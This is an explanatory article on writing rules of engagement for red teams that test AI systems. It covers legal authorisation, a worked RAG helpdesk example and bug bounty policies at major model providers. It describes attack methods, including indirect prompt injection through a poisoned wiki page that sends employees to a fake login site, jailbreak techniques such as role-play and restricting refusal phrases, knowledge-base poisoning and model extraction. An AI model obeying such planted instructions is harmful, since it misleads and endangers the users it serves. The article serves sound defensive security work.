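# Rules of engagement for AI red teams: limits on deceiving staff, access to model weights, and assumed footholds

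## What rules of engagement are and which parts of an AI system they cover

A red team is a group of people, or software acting for them, authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from the military. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US armed forces used it formally as early as the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" stood for the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the federal guidance on the subject, officially defines a *red team* in its online glossary as people authorised and organised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, so that the defenders learn what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

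Before a red team starts, it agrees with the system's owner on rules of engagement, which set what it may touch, which methods it may use, and when it must stop. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published as NIST Special Publication 800-115, provides the standard vocabulary for these rules. It defines penetration testing as security testing that mimics real attacks to find ways around a system's protections, often using real attack tools on live systems and data. Most penetration tests look for several small weaknesses that together give more access than any one would alone. Penetration testing overlaps with red teaming, but a red team usually imitates a particular kind of adversary and may use a penetration test to do so.

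In the same guide, rules of engagement are detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before the test and that give the testers authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. According to Scarfone and colleagues, they hold the same information as an ordinary assessment plan but also authorise acts that the organisation normally prohibits. Almost any company's policy forbids breaking into a server, for example.

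The guide's template has seven parts. The introduction records the test's purpose, its scope (the systems and methods it covers), the assumptions and the risks. The logistics part lists every tester and the people to call, the schedule, the places from which testers may work and the tools they may bring. The communication part covers how often the parties will talk and the criteria for halting, including what testers do if they damage something or find a real intruder. The fourth part lists the targets and has an "exclude list" of systems that nobody may touch, such as the guide's example of a payroll database too important to risk. The execution part covers which activities are permitted and forbidden, whether testers may install or change files, and how they store and destroy the data they collect. The last two parts are the reporting requirements and a signature page, signed by at least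 the test team's leader and the organisation's senior management.

The parties have to decide whether to allow social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, information or help. Scarfone and colleagues treat it as a normal testing technique and give the example of a tester who phones a help desk, poses as an employee and asks for a new password.

### Why the permission has to be in writing

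The main US statute on computer crime is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Most of its offences depend on whether the accused had access "without authorization" or went beyond the access they had. A tester and a thief may send identical traffic to the same server, but the tester has permission from someone entitled to give it. Obtaining information from a protected computer without authorisation carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, and up to five years if the offender acted for commercial gain or the information was worth more than $5,000. Anyone who knowingly sends code or commands to a protected computer and so intentionally causes damage needs authorisation for the damage too, which is why careful rules of engagement cover whether testers may disrupt a service as well as whether they may enter it.

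The *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the Justice Department's manual, last updated in May 2022, sets the charging policy for federal prosecutors. It rules out a charge of access without authorisation where a person or body with the authority to grant access had granted it, and directs prosecutors to decline cases of good-faith security research. The policy gives a tester less protection than signed authorisation, because it creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court, and the statute separately allows some victims to sue. If the owner expressly revokes authorisation during a test, for instance in a clear written notice, the department regards any further access as unauthorised.

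A case from Iowa shows that the parties to a signed agreement can still disagree about what it permits. Gary De Mercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security company Coalfire, say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the Iowa Judicial Branch hired them to test its computers and buildings, with physical testing authorised at five locations. On September 11, 2019, county officers arrested them while they were working in the Dallas County Courthouse. The Judicial Branch confirmed that it had hired Coalfire but said the agreement "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building, as SC Magazine reported in *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*. Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) announced the dismissal of the charges in January 2020. The testers' lawsuit ended in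 January 2026, when the defendants agreed to pay $600,000, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

The client and the testers had read the same agreement differently. Jurisdiction was also a problem, because the client was a state body and the officers who arrived answered to a county. Scarfone and colleagues had advised in 2008 that testers of physical security carry a signed form, with contact details, to show to the police. Even that may not be enough, because Diaz says six law enforcement officials had told the pair they were free to go just before their troubles began.

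### Two activities called AI red teaming

People use "AI red teaming" for two different jobs. The first is probing a model for harmful outputs. The tester types prompts and checks whether the model produces text or images that its maker meant to prevent, such as hate speech or instructions for a crime. The second is attacking the whole system that contains the model, including its software, data and connections, much as a penetration tester would.

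Official definitions have not separated the two kinds of red teaming. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, which covers both. Feffer and colleagues compared six public exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Bing Chat, and found no consensus on goals, on the access testers received or on what the organisers disclosed. Crowdsourced testers worked through an API (a connection by which one program sends requests to another) under time limits, and some of them kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Experts had more time and sometimes a version of the model without its safety guardrails. Feffer and colleagues conclude that regulators can take reassurance from such a loosely defined term without knowing what anybody tested.

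*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's own red team did both jobs. In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts images as well as text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activity when the request came as text, but often complied when the team wrote the same kind of request on an image. The team found this weakness in the model just by sending it inputs. In another operation, the team tested an application that processes video with AI. They found an outdated video component and sent the application a specially made file, which caused its server to make requests to internal resources that outsiders should not be able to reach. Prompting the model would not have exposed this flaw, because the model played no part in it.

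The research literature is split in the same way. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional security red teams. None of the conventional papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or having a "pre-engagement" stage, when the parties write the rules of engagement. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but the finding suggests that much AI red teaming has gone ahead without the written rules that security testers regard as the first step.

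Some researchers would keep AI red teaming separate from cybersecurity, arguing that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a young practice. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest way in, whether or not it is through the AI component. They seem to be right on the narrower question of permission, because a test of a whole system soon reaches property that belongs to someone else.

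### The layers of a helpdesk assistant

A company might give its employees an internal helpdesk assistant. When an employee types a question into a chat window, the assistant searches the company wiki, passes what it finds to a commercial language model through an API, and shows the reply. It can also open a support ticket or send a password reset link. The company that makes and serves the model is the provider, and the company that built the assistant on top of it is the deployer. The model consists of weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so the provider keeps them on its own servers and sells only use of the model.

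| Layer | In the helpdesk assistant | Who can authorise a test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | The commercial language model | The provider |
| Application | The chat window, the standing instructions to the model, the filters, the code that joins the parts | The deployer |
| Knowledge base | The wiki pages and the search index built from them | The deployer, though many employees can edit the pages |
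| Tools | Ticketing and password resets | The deployer, and often the vendor of each tool |
| Infrastructure | Servers, network, login system, the secret key for the API | The deployer and its cloud host; the provider for the machines that run the model |
| People | Employees who ask, helpdesk staff who answer tickets, wiki editors, administrators | The employer, within employment and privacy law |

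The deployer can authorise testing of only some of the parts listed in this table. For networks, Scarfone and colleagues say that when a third party hosts part of a system, that party usually has to consent in writing as well, and the same applies to machines that several organisations share. A deployer can therefore let testers read its code and attack its wiki, but it cannot authorise an attack on the provider's servers, and what it may do to the model through the API depends on the provider's terms.

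### One question, step by step

The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant documents from a knowledge base and gives them to the model with the question. Suppose an employee writes, "I have a new phone and can't log in from home. What do I do?"

1. Some time earlier, the application has cut the wiki into passages of a few paragraphs and turned each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The application keeps the lists in an index.
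2. When the question arrives, the application turns it into a list of numbers in the same way.
3. The application compares the question's list *q* with each passage's list *d*. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖), which comes to 1 when the two point in the same direction. It keeps the passages with the highest scores, perhaps five, and one of them explains how to move the login app to a new phone.
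4. The application joins the company's standing instructions, the five passages and the question into one text and sends it to the provider.
5. The model generates a reply on the provider's machines. The reply may be an answer for the employee or a request to use a tool, such as opening a ticket, which the application then carries out.

The weights stay the same throughout. The assistant's information about the company reaches the model as text in step 4. The model can't reliably tell the company's instructions from text in a wiki page, so an attacker can hide instructions in content that the model will read, a method called indirect prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who call it cross-prompt injection, report that RAG systems are often susceptible and that they have used it in several operations to change a model's behaviour and extract private data. In the helpdesk assistant,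 a sentence on the right wiki page could tell the model to send employees to a fake login site. The search in step 3 would have to pick that passage, and the attacker would need to be able to edit the page. An outsider may need weeks to get that access, while an employee who already has it could make the change in a minute.

The 2008 template has no field for most of these parts. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), lists what the parties should add: the model version, its standing instructions where known, the filters, the retrieval sources, the connected tools, the state of any memory and the user role the testers play. Readers need these details to interpret a result. For example, if retrieval was off during testing, a clean report on the helpdesk assistant gives no information about its vulnerability to poisoned wiki pages.

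### What testers know and where they start

Rules of engagement also set how much the testers know. For ordinary software, Scarfone and colleagues call a technique white-box if it analyses the source code and black-box if it works on the finished program without knowledge of the code; grey-box testing combines the two. People who test AI use the words more loosely. Black-box testers have no inside knowledge and can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box testers have some, such as the standing instructions or a diagram of the application. White-box testers have full access to the internals, which may include the weights, and with the weights they can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a chosen output. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that most commercial systems do not offer that much access. A single test can mix the levels. The helpdesk company can give its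 testers all its code and every wiki page, but the model will still be a black box to them because the company has never had the weights either.

A tester's starting position is separate from what the tester knows about the system. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish external tests, which begin outside the organisation's defences, from internal tests, in which testers play a trusted insider or an attacker who has already got in. Internal testers often receive an ordinary user's account, and sometimes an administrator's. When the same people run both tests, their guide recommends doing the external one first, because inside knowledge would make it less valid. Security testers call a granted starting position an "assumed breach" or a foothold assumption.

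For a system like the helpdesk assistant, three rules strongly affect what a red team can find. The first forbids testers to deceive or pressure the company's staff. The second allows them to question the model but not to obtain, or try to obtain, a copy of its weights. The third gives them a foothold. For example, the company may place one of their documents in the wiki before the test begins so that they do not have to break in.

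## Rules for testing a company's AI assistant

A company that wants a red team to test its helpdesk assistant can draw on two recent guides from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a public body, when it writes the rules. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out fifteen steps, from deciding to hold a test to following up after repairs. The institute revised it in March 2025 after trying the method on a system that uses RAG. An annex, the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), refers to a sample report on a chatbot that, like the helpdesk assistant, works with a company's internal data.

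The other guide is the GenAI Red Teaming Manual 1.0 (2026) from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page presents the manual as an eight-phase method. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the parties set the rules of engagement in the first phase, planning and scoping. NeuralTrust described the manual in July, when the draft was still open for public comment.

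Neither guide is a ready-made contract, and much of the older practice still applies. In its earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, OWASP (2025) told teams to follow existing standards on authorisation, logging, reporting and data disposal. Most headings of the 2008 NIST template therefore carry over to an AI assistant, but the company has to rethink their contents.

### Targets

*SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding*, a chapter of an online handbook for AI red teamers, gives "all systems" as an example of a scope that is too vague. (An SOW, or statement of work, is the contract that sets a project's aims and deliverables.) To get a precise list, the Japan AI Safety Institute has testers start from diagrams of the system and its network. They then sort every component by origin (commercial service, open-source software or in-house work), which largely determines how much of it they can reach.

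| Origin | Example in the helpdesk assistant | What testers can reach | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | The language model | Inputs, outputs and perhaps some logs | No weights, unknown training data, little information about the provider's safeguards, caps on queries |
| Open-source software | A free model that the company runs to compute embeddings | Code, settings, full logs and the model's weights | Few limits if only the company uses it |
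| In-house work | The chat window, standing instructions and filters | Code, design documents, settings and full logs | Few limits if only the company uses it |

For the commercial model, the institute regards black-box testing as practically the only option. Testers will struggle to find out whether the model leaks personal information from its training data, because they don't know what the data contained. The provider has often already defended against well-known attacks, so the institute suggests checking those defences and then concentrating on the newest methods. Testers should also avoid overloading the service, either with too many queries or with a single query that takes enormous computing effort, because other customers depend on it. The provider's terms may impose further limits.

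Testers can go much further with the other components. They can read the filter's code and look for requests it would miss. They can use the embedding model's weights to calculate which wording would bring a wiki page to the top of the search results. They can even try to overload a component that only the company uses. The institute warns that a company's modified copy of old open-source software may lack protections that later versions have.

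The target list should also record what each tool has permission to do. An assistant that can send a password reset link only to the person asking is much less dangerous than one that can reset any account in the company. The institute wants the people who plan the attacks to be independent of the managers who run the system. This independence matters for the target list because a manager who knows where the weak points are may prefer to leave them off.

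### Environment and access points

Testers can attack the live assistant, a staging copy, or a version still in development. The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a live test can slow the service for users or stop it unexpectedly. If a system learns from its conversations, hostile inputs can also make it worse, so the parties should discuss beforehand how fully they can restore it. The helpdesk assistant's weights don't change, but a false wiki page or a bogus support ticket would remain after the conversation ended.

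A staging copy avoids most of this, though the institute cautions that results there may differ from those on the live system. If the live wiki has 20,000 pages and the staging wiki has 200, a page planted in staging competes with far fewer others to be among the five passages that reach the model, so the test would overstate the danger. The sample contract in *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* limits testing to the staging and development systems. This limit is a sensible default for the helpdesk assistant if the company copies the whole wiki into staging, with personal details removed.

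The rules also need to say where testers connect from. The institute gives three examples of access points, and each suggests a different attacker:

- **The internet.** The attacker is usually an outsider with no inside knowledge, although an insider could also attack from there.
- **An office.** The attacker may be an employee, a contractor or an outsider who has already got past the firewall.
- **A data centre.** The attacker may be an administrator or someone who has broken into the building.

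The team only lists the candidates during planning. It chooses among them later for each attack scenario, and may use a simulation or a review on paper instead if a real attempt would be too risky or difficult.

Testers who have to start from the internet might spend the whole test trying to reach an internal helpdesk assistant's chat window, and so learn little about the assistant itself. OWASP advises that grey-box or assumed-breach testing may be more useful than black-box testing for systems deeply integrated into a business. The company could give the testers two ordinary employee accounts, one of which can edit the wiki, the assistant's standing instructions, and access to its logs.

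### Methods and proof

According to NeuralTrust, the exploitation phase of the OWASP manual includes prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to disregard its safety limits), poisoning of training data and knowledge bases, and model extraction (reconstructing all or part of a model from its answers). The helpdesk company can let testers inject prompts and poison a copy of its wiki, but only the provider can permit model extraction or the poisoning of its training data.

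Rules about methods should also settle how far testers go to prove a weakness. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes three levels: indicating that an attack might succeed, gathering evidence of how likely it is to succeed, and confirming that it does. If a tester gets the assistant to prepare a password reset for someone else's account, the prepared request is good evidence of a weakness. Sending it would confirm the weakness but might lock out a real employee, so the rules could require testers to send resets only to accounts created for the test.

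A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the institute asks teams to define success in advance and fix the number of attempts. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works one time in twenty has about a 60% chance of being missed in ten attempts and about a 5% chance in sixty. A cap on queries can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is, so the report should give the number of attempts beside each result.

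Some attacks will be too dangerous to run. The institute has the team first check each scenario for ethical, legal and social problems. If the team drops a high-risk scenario because of such problems, the institute still wants it in the report. For example, testers might notice that a poisoned page could make the assistant send reset links to the whole workforce. They could describe the route, the permission that makes it possible and their reason for not trying it. Otherwise the company's managers might assume the assistant had passed that test.

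### Data, records and cleaning up

A company wiki may hold home addresses, passwords and notes about customers. The sample rules in *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* forbid testers to seek live customer data or personal information from the live system unless they have explicit authorisation and supervision. For the helpdesk assistant, the company could invent employee records and challenge the testers to extract those. Using real records would add a risk, because any passage the assistant retrieves also goes to the model's provider, which may keep it in its logs.

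The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends that a company hiring outside testers sign an agreement with them that covers confidential information and security measures, prohibits subcontracting and provides for audits where necessary. It also suggests a clause on who is liable if something goes wrong.

The institute says testers working by hand should send their traffic through a proxy, a relay that keeps a copy of every attack, and take screenshots when an attack succeeds. The company needs these records to repeat the attack after a repair and see whether the repair works. The records would also be useful to a criminal, so the company has to protect them and decide how long to keep them.

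At the end of the test, the institute has the team ask the company to suspend or delete temporary accounts and restore any defences it relaxed. In a RAG system, deleting a planted page from the wiki does not necessarily remove its passages from the search index, so someone also has to update the index and check that the text has gone. If the assistant keeps a memory between conversations, someone has to check that too. NeuralTrust says one phase of the OWASP manual examines whether an attack can outlast a chat session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools.

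### When to stop and whom to tell

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the parties to agree before the test begins on the damage they expect, the criteria for stopping or continuing, and the steps for repairing any damage. For the helpdesk assistant, testers might have to stop if a real employee receives a false answer produced by the test, if the assistant slows noticeably, or if they find real personal data.

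Testers should report urgent findings before the final report. The sample rules in *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* require them to report a critical weakness within an hour, then pause until the client advises them. Under the same rules, testers who find a way to run their own code on a server collect evidence, tell the client's security lead and go no further. The chapter recommends at least two contacts on each side, which matters if the first person is unavailable in an emergency.

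An attack exercise can swamp a monitoring system with alerts, so the institute suggests that the team ask the company to suppress some of them or exclude the test from monitoring. But it also warns that a real attack may come during the test, and it wants the final report to record whether the system's operators noticed the testers' successes, which they are unlikely to do without alerts. If the company wants to measure detection, it should leave monitoring on and tell one or two senior people about the test, so that they can distinguish the testers from an intruder.

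### Why a company might forbid deceiving its staff

The sample rules in *SOW, Rules of Engagement, and Onboarding* include the sentence "Social engineering of staff is out of scope for this engagement." At the helpdesk company, this clause would rule out phoning to ask for a new password, which the 2008 NIST guide treats as normal. The handbook chapter doesn't explain the exclusion, but several reasons are easy to see.

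Deceiving employees during a test can humiliate them. Someone who gives a password to a convincing caller may spend weeks worrying about their job, even if the company promises not to discipline anyone. Managers consented to the test on behalf of the company, which owns the computers, but employees did not agree to be deceived, and it is much less clear that managers can consent to that for them. Deception may also damage trust, because a support worker who has fallen for one fake emergency may treat the next real one with suspicion.

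Targeting people also complicates the law, because permission to enter the company's computers does not settle what testers may do to its employees. California, for instance, requires everyone on a confidential call to consent before anyone records it. A tester who poses as a supplier or a bank also involves an organisation that has not agreed to the test. And since the handbook chapter treats any act outside the agreed scope as unauthorised access, a tester who ignored the ban and tricked someone into revealing a password could lose legal protection for whatever they did with it.

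Tricking employees into handing over logins also makes the test a worse measure of the assistant. If an employee has a 30% chance of handing over a login, and an attack on the assistant has a 50% chance of working once the tester has that login, the whole attack succeeds 15% of the time. If the company then trains its staff and the first figure falls to 10%, the overall rate drops to 5%, although nobody has changed the assistant. The testers also learn less about the assistant, because even at the original 30%, twenty phone calls would produce only about six logins and so about six chances to attack it.

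Deceiving staff also takes time. Someone has to invent the stories, research the targets, get approval from the legal and personnel departments, and explain the deception to employees afterwards. In a two-week test of an AI assistant, this leaves less time for testing the assistant itself.

### Persuading the model is a different matter

The same rules will normally let testers lie to the model as much as they like, though the provider's terms still apply. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists role-play among the standard attacks, along with telling the model how to begin its answer and restricting the phrases it could use to refuse. In one of its sample scenarios, an attacker poses as a member of the organisation and asks the model for that member's confidential information. Testers could try almost the same trick on a human support worker, but that would raise objections about consent and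 distress. Persuading the model also tests the product directly.

Deceiving the assistant can also deceive staff. If a tester persuades the assistant to open a support ticket saying that an executive urgently needs a new password, the person who reads the ticket becomes a target of social engineering. A false wiki page can likewise mislead any employee who opens it or asks the assistant about the subject. A clause that only forbids "social engineering of staff" leaves testers to guess whether these attacks are allowed.

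A clearer rule would forbid any test output from reaching an employee who has not agreed to receive it. The company could then send tickets from the test accounts to a separate queue and keep the planted pages in a copy of the wiki. Testers could still deceive the model in any way.

This stricter wording limits what testers can learn. OWASP's approach covers interactions between AI outputs and human users, with over-reliance and social engineering among the risks to identify. In one of its examples, an attacker posts a review containing a harmful link, the model repeats the link in a summary, and a user clicks on it. Under the exclusion, testers could show that the helpdesk assistant repeats a harmful link, but could not find out how many employees would trust it because it came from the company's own assistant.

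### Real attackers deceive staff

Critics of the exclusion can point out that criminals won't respect it. Someone who wants to alter the wiki may find it easier to deceive an employee by phone than to get past the login system. OWASP itself describes attackers who imitate the voice or face of a victim's boss to demand money or secrets. A company that never tests its staff may spend heavily on its assistant's filters without checking the easiest way in.

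The objection is sound for the company's overall security, but the test of the assistant doesn't have to include the deception. The company can run a separate social engineering exercise, with its own approvals and arrangements for looking after staff. That exercise would estimate *s* while the test of the assistant estimates *a*, and multiplying the two would give a rough figure for the whole attack. The figure would be rough because real attackers choose whom to call, and the employee they fool may have more or fewer rights on the wiki than the account the testers used.

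Another option is to ask employees to volunteer to receive deceptive messages at some point in the next three months, without knowing when or in what form. This addresses most of the objection about consent, and it works well for testing whether people believe a poisoned answer from the assistant. But volunteers know a trick is coming and are probably more careful than their colleagues, so the results are likely to understate the danger.

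The company can also grant a foothold by giving the testers what a deceived employee would have given them, such as a login or a document already in the wiki. All twenty attempts in the earlier example would then target the assistant. The test would not measure how hard it is to gain the foothold, and the report has to state that the company granted it. This seems the best arrangement for most tests of a helpdesk assistant, and a company that has doubts about its telephone procedures can test them separately.

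Excluding staff from the test is wrong when a person is one of the safeguards being tested. Suppose the assistant can only propose password resets, and a support worker has to approve each one. The company relies on that worker to notice bad requests, so a test without the worker can't show whether the protection works. The rules should then include the approvers in the test, require that they be told some requests over the coming weeks will be false, and keep individual names out of the report. A company also has reason to include its staff if it wants to know how well it would detect and respond to a complete attack.

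### How common are such rules?

One handbook is not enough to establish how often contracts forbid deceiving staff. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence about the instructions that AI red teams receive. It reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers and 190 used software.

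An appendix classifies 20 of the 38 manual works by the constraints they placed on methods, listing sixteen as unrestricted and four as restricted. The share of all 38 with restrictions could therefore be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other eighteen had them, to 58%, if all of them did.

Elsewhere in the paper, Feffer and colleagues describe limits on two of the sixteen "unrestricted" exercises. A Meta exercise told people to avoid clearly offensive wording and keep each message to thirty words. A competition to attack AI agents, connected with the UK's AI Security Institute, had specific rules of engagement. Reclassifying both as restricted would change the count to fourteen unrestricted and six restricted.

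One of the four restricted works closely resembles a conventional penetration test. Security professionals received $2,000 for ten hours of attacking computer systems. Their instructions banned destructive acts such as deleting data but told them to "document their feasibility". The Japanese guide recommends much the same for dangerous scenarios. If an action seemed likely to do more harm than good, the professionals had to pause and ask for explicit permission.

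Many of the other exercises gave people a chat window and asked them to make a model misbehave. An early Anthropic exercise, for example, encouraged participants to be creative and set no limits on what they did. The participants had no way to poison a wiki or phone a support worker, so the organisers had little reason to write rules about either. This limited access partly explains why so many exercises were unrestricted.

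The sample is a poor guide to private contracts because Feffer and colleagues worked only from public reports and excluded red teaming in other fields, such as conventional cybersecurity, where staff exclusions would be most relevant. Some of the reports did not describe their instructions at all, and organisers may have explained further rules in person. Instructions given to testers may also leave out conditions that lawyers agreed separately. The review shows that published AI red teaming has often gone ahead without restrictions on method, but not what proportion of companies forbid testers to deceive their employees.

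In the same paper, Feffer and colleagues offer evidence that the wording of instructions affects what a red team finds. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI model used each version to write 100 attacks, refined them automatically and tried them on five models, identical to it or different. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. A separate model scored every response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

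Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they did not. The sets of instructions also differed in other ways, so both gaps may partly reflect those differences. Still, Feffer and colleagues make a good case that a success rate means little unless readers know what the testers were asked to do. They did not vary the lists of permitted and forbidden acts separately, so the experiment does not measure how many weaknesses a ban on a particular method would hide.

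## What model providers let outsiders test

The rules for the helpdesk assistant cover testers under contract with the company. Large AI companies also publish rules under which anyone may attack certain products without negotiating first. Most of these rules belong to a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Other companies run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports but pays nothing. Both serve as standing rules of engagement because they list targets and forbidden methods. Many also include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith within the rules.

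Many AI companies publish no such rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies from AI product lists by the market research company Gartner. Of these, 96 had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities or listed AI products as targets.

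### Four providers compared

Microsoft's rules for security testing of its online services apply to all testers, including bounty hunters and customers testing their own systems. Its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, add payment terms and legal promises. Anthropic's bounty rules date from May 2026. OpenAI's security bounty rules, described below, date from July 2024 and may have changed since. In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for ways of misusing its products that do not count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026).

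Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The announcement does not cover deception of staff or legal protection, so it does not show whether Google permits the first or offers the second. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists the main rewards.

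| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | No rule in the 2025 announcement | Ban, which also covers using Microsoft's services to deceive others | No clause in the 2024 rules of engagement | Ban, which also covers contractors and representatives |
| Extracting weights | Up to $5,000 for model theft, according to Expert Insights | Ban without explicit permission, although Microsoft rates the theft of confidential weights as a critical flaw | Ban on accessing confidential company data; possible reward for academic research on disclosure of weights | No separate rule; general ban on acquiring or keeping data |
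| Other users' data | Up to $15,000 for flaws that leak sensitive data | Ban without explicit permission; testers who reach data by accident must stop, report it and delete it | Ban; testers must stop, report and delete | Ban; testers must report accidental access |
| Jailbreaks | No reward; users report them through the product | Testing encouraged, but no reward for harmful content alone | No reward in the public programmes; occasional private campaigns | No reward; a separate programme takes applications |
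| Legal protection | No promise in the 2025 announcement | No legal action over good-faith research; third parties may still sue | Safe harbour, including for research on model behaviour | No legal action if Anthropic alone judges that the researcher acted in good faith |

The bans on deceiving staff matter more in a public programme than in a private test, because thousands of strangers may take part in a bounty. If they could all phone the support desk with invented emergencies, the desk would have trouble doing its job.

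In a contract for a paid test, "out of scope" normally marks something that testers may not touch. In a bounty programme it may only mean that a report earns no money, so researchers have to check what a company permits as well as what it rewards. Microsoft, for example, encourages people to try to bypass the restrictions in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives. But its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its consumer AI assistant, pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the person who typed it. OpenAI's 2024 rules likewise offered no money for jailbreaks but extended the safe harbour to people who studied them. Anthropic, by contrast, lists social engineering among the findings it will not pay for and also forbids it in a separate clause.

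### Why most bounties exclude jailbreaks

Among the policies Piao and colleagues collected, eleven entries dealt with jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them. OpenAI's 2024 rules state that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." An engineer can close an open database and check that it stays closed, but fixing a jailbreak may require further training, and a reworded version may work the following week. Google has also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct reports about content to the feedback button inside each product because it records details that Google's safety teams need, such as the model version.

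Companies pay for reports of attacks that affect other users. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts prompt injections in which an attacker's text takes over another person's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time, which spares OpenAI from investigating flukes but also excludes some serious attacks. An email that hijacks one agent in twenty would not qualify, yet an attacker who sent it to a hundred people could expect to hijack five agents.

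Excluding jailbreaks makes sense for a programme built around quick repairs, but it gives outside testers less reason to look for harmful content. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved content safety, while the companies concentrated on technical flaws. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, because journalists and users can see an offensive answer more easily than a stolen file.

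### Paying for a route to the weights

In 2023, Google published its first detailed criteria for AI bugs. It accepted attacks that extracted the exact weights or architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) of a confidential model. It excluded attacks that recovered them imprecisely and attacks on models that were not confidential. Google also accepted the extraction of sensitive training data and hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account. In the first year, it received over 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six led a product team to make a change (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*).

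In October 2025, Google announced a programme that replaced these arrangements with a single set of rules and reward tables. By then the company had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. But Expert Insights lists rewards of up to $20,000 for "rogue actions" in Google's leading products, so the company probably pays for the damage an injection does, not for the injection alone.

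Model theft stayed on the list, with a reward of up to $5,000, a modest sum for what may be among the company's most valuable property. Companies generally pay at least as much for AI flaws as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounty programmes in which Piao and colleagues found public AI rewards, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

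Microsoft's position is less clear. Its rules of engagement list extracting model weights as an example of forbidden access to data, but the November 2024 version of its severity classification for AI flaws gives "model stealing" the top rating, Critical, when the weights are confidential. Microsoft's definition of model stealing includes making a functionally equivalent copy of a model from its answers alone, which Google's 2023 criteria would have excluded as inexact. Model stealing belongs to a category called inferential information disclosure, for which the Copilot programme normally pays up to $8,000.

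A thief might also find the weights in badly protected storage. Microsoft (2023) classes such exposure as ordinary information disclosure, for which the Copilot programme normally pays up to $12,000. But the rules of engagement forbid testers to interact with storage accounts they do not own. A researcher who came across an exposed account could report its address but not look inside to confirm that it held a model.

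These rules are compatible if Microsoft wants testers to show that a weakness exists without exploiting it. Testers must report a flaw as soon as they identify it, may not go beyond an initial proof of concept, and lose the reward if they break the rules. It is hard to decide what counts as an initial proof. A tester might recover a small part of the weights to show that a method works, as researchers have done with one layer of a production model, but even a small part may be confidential. Asking first is safest, because Microsoft invites such questions and treats earlier contact as a significant factor when deciding whether a violation was in good faith.

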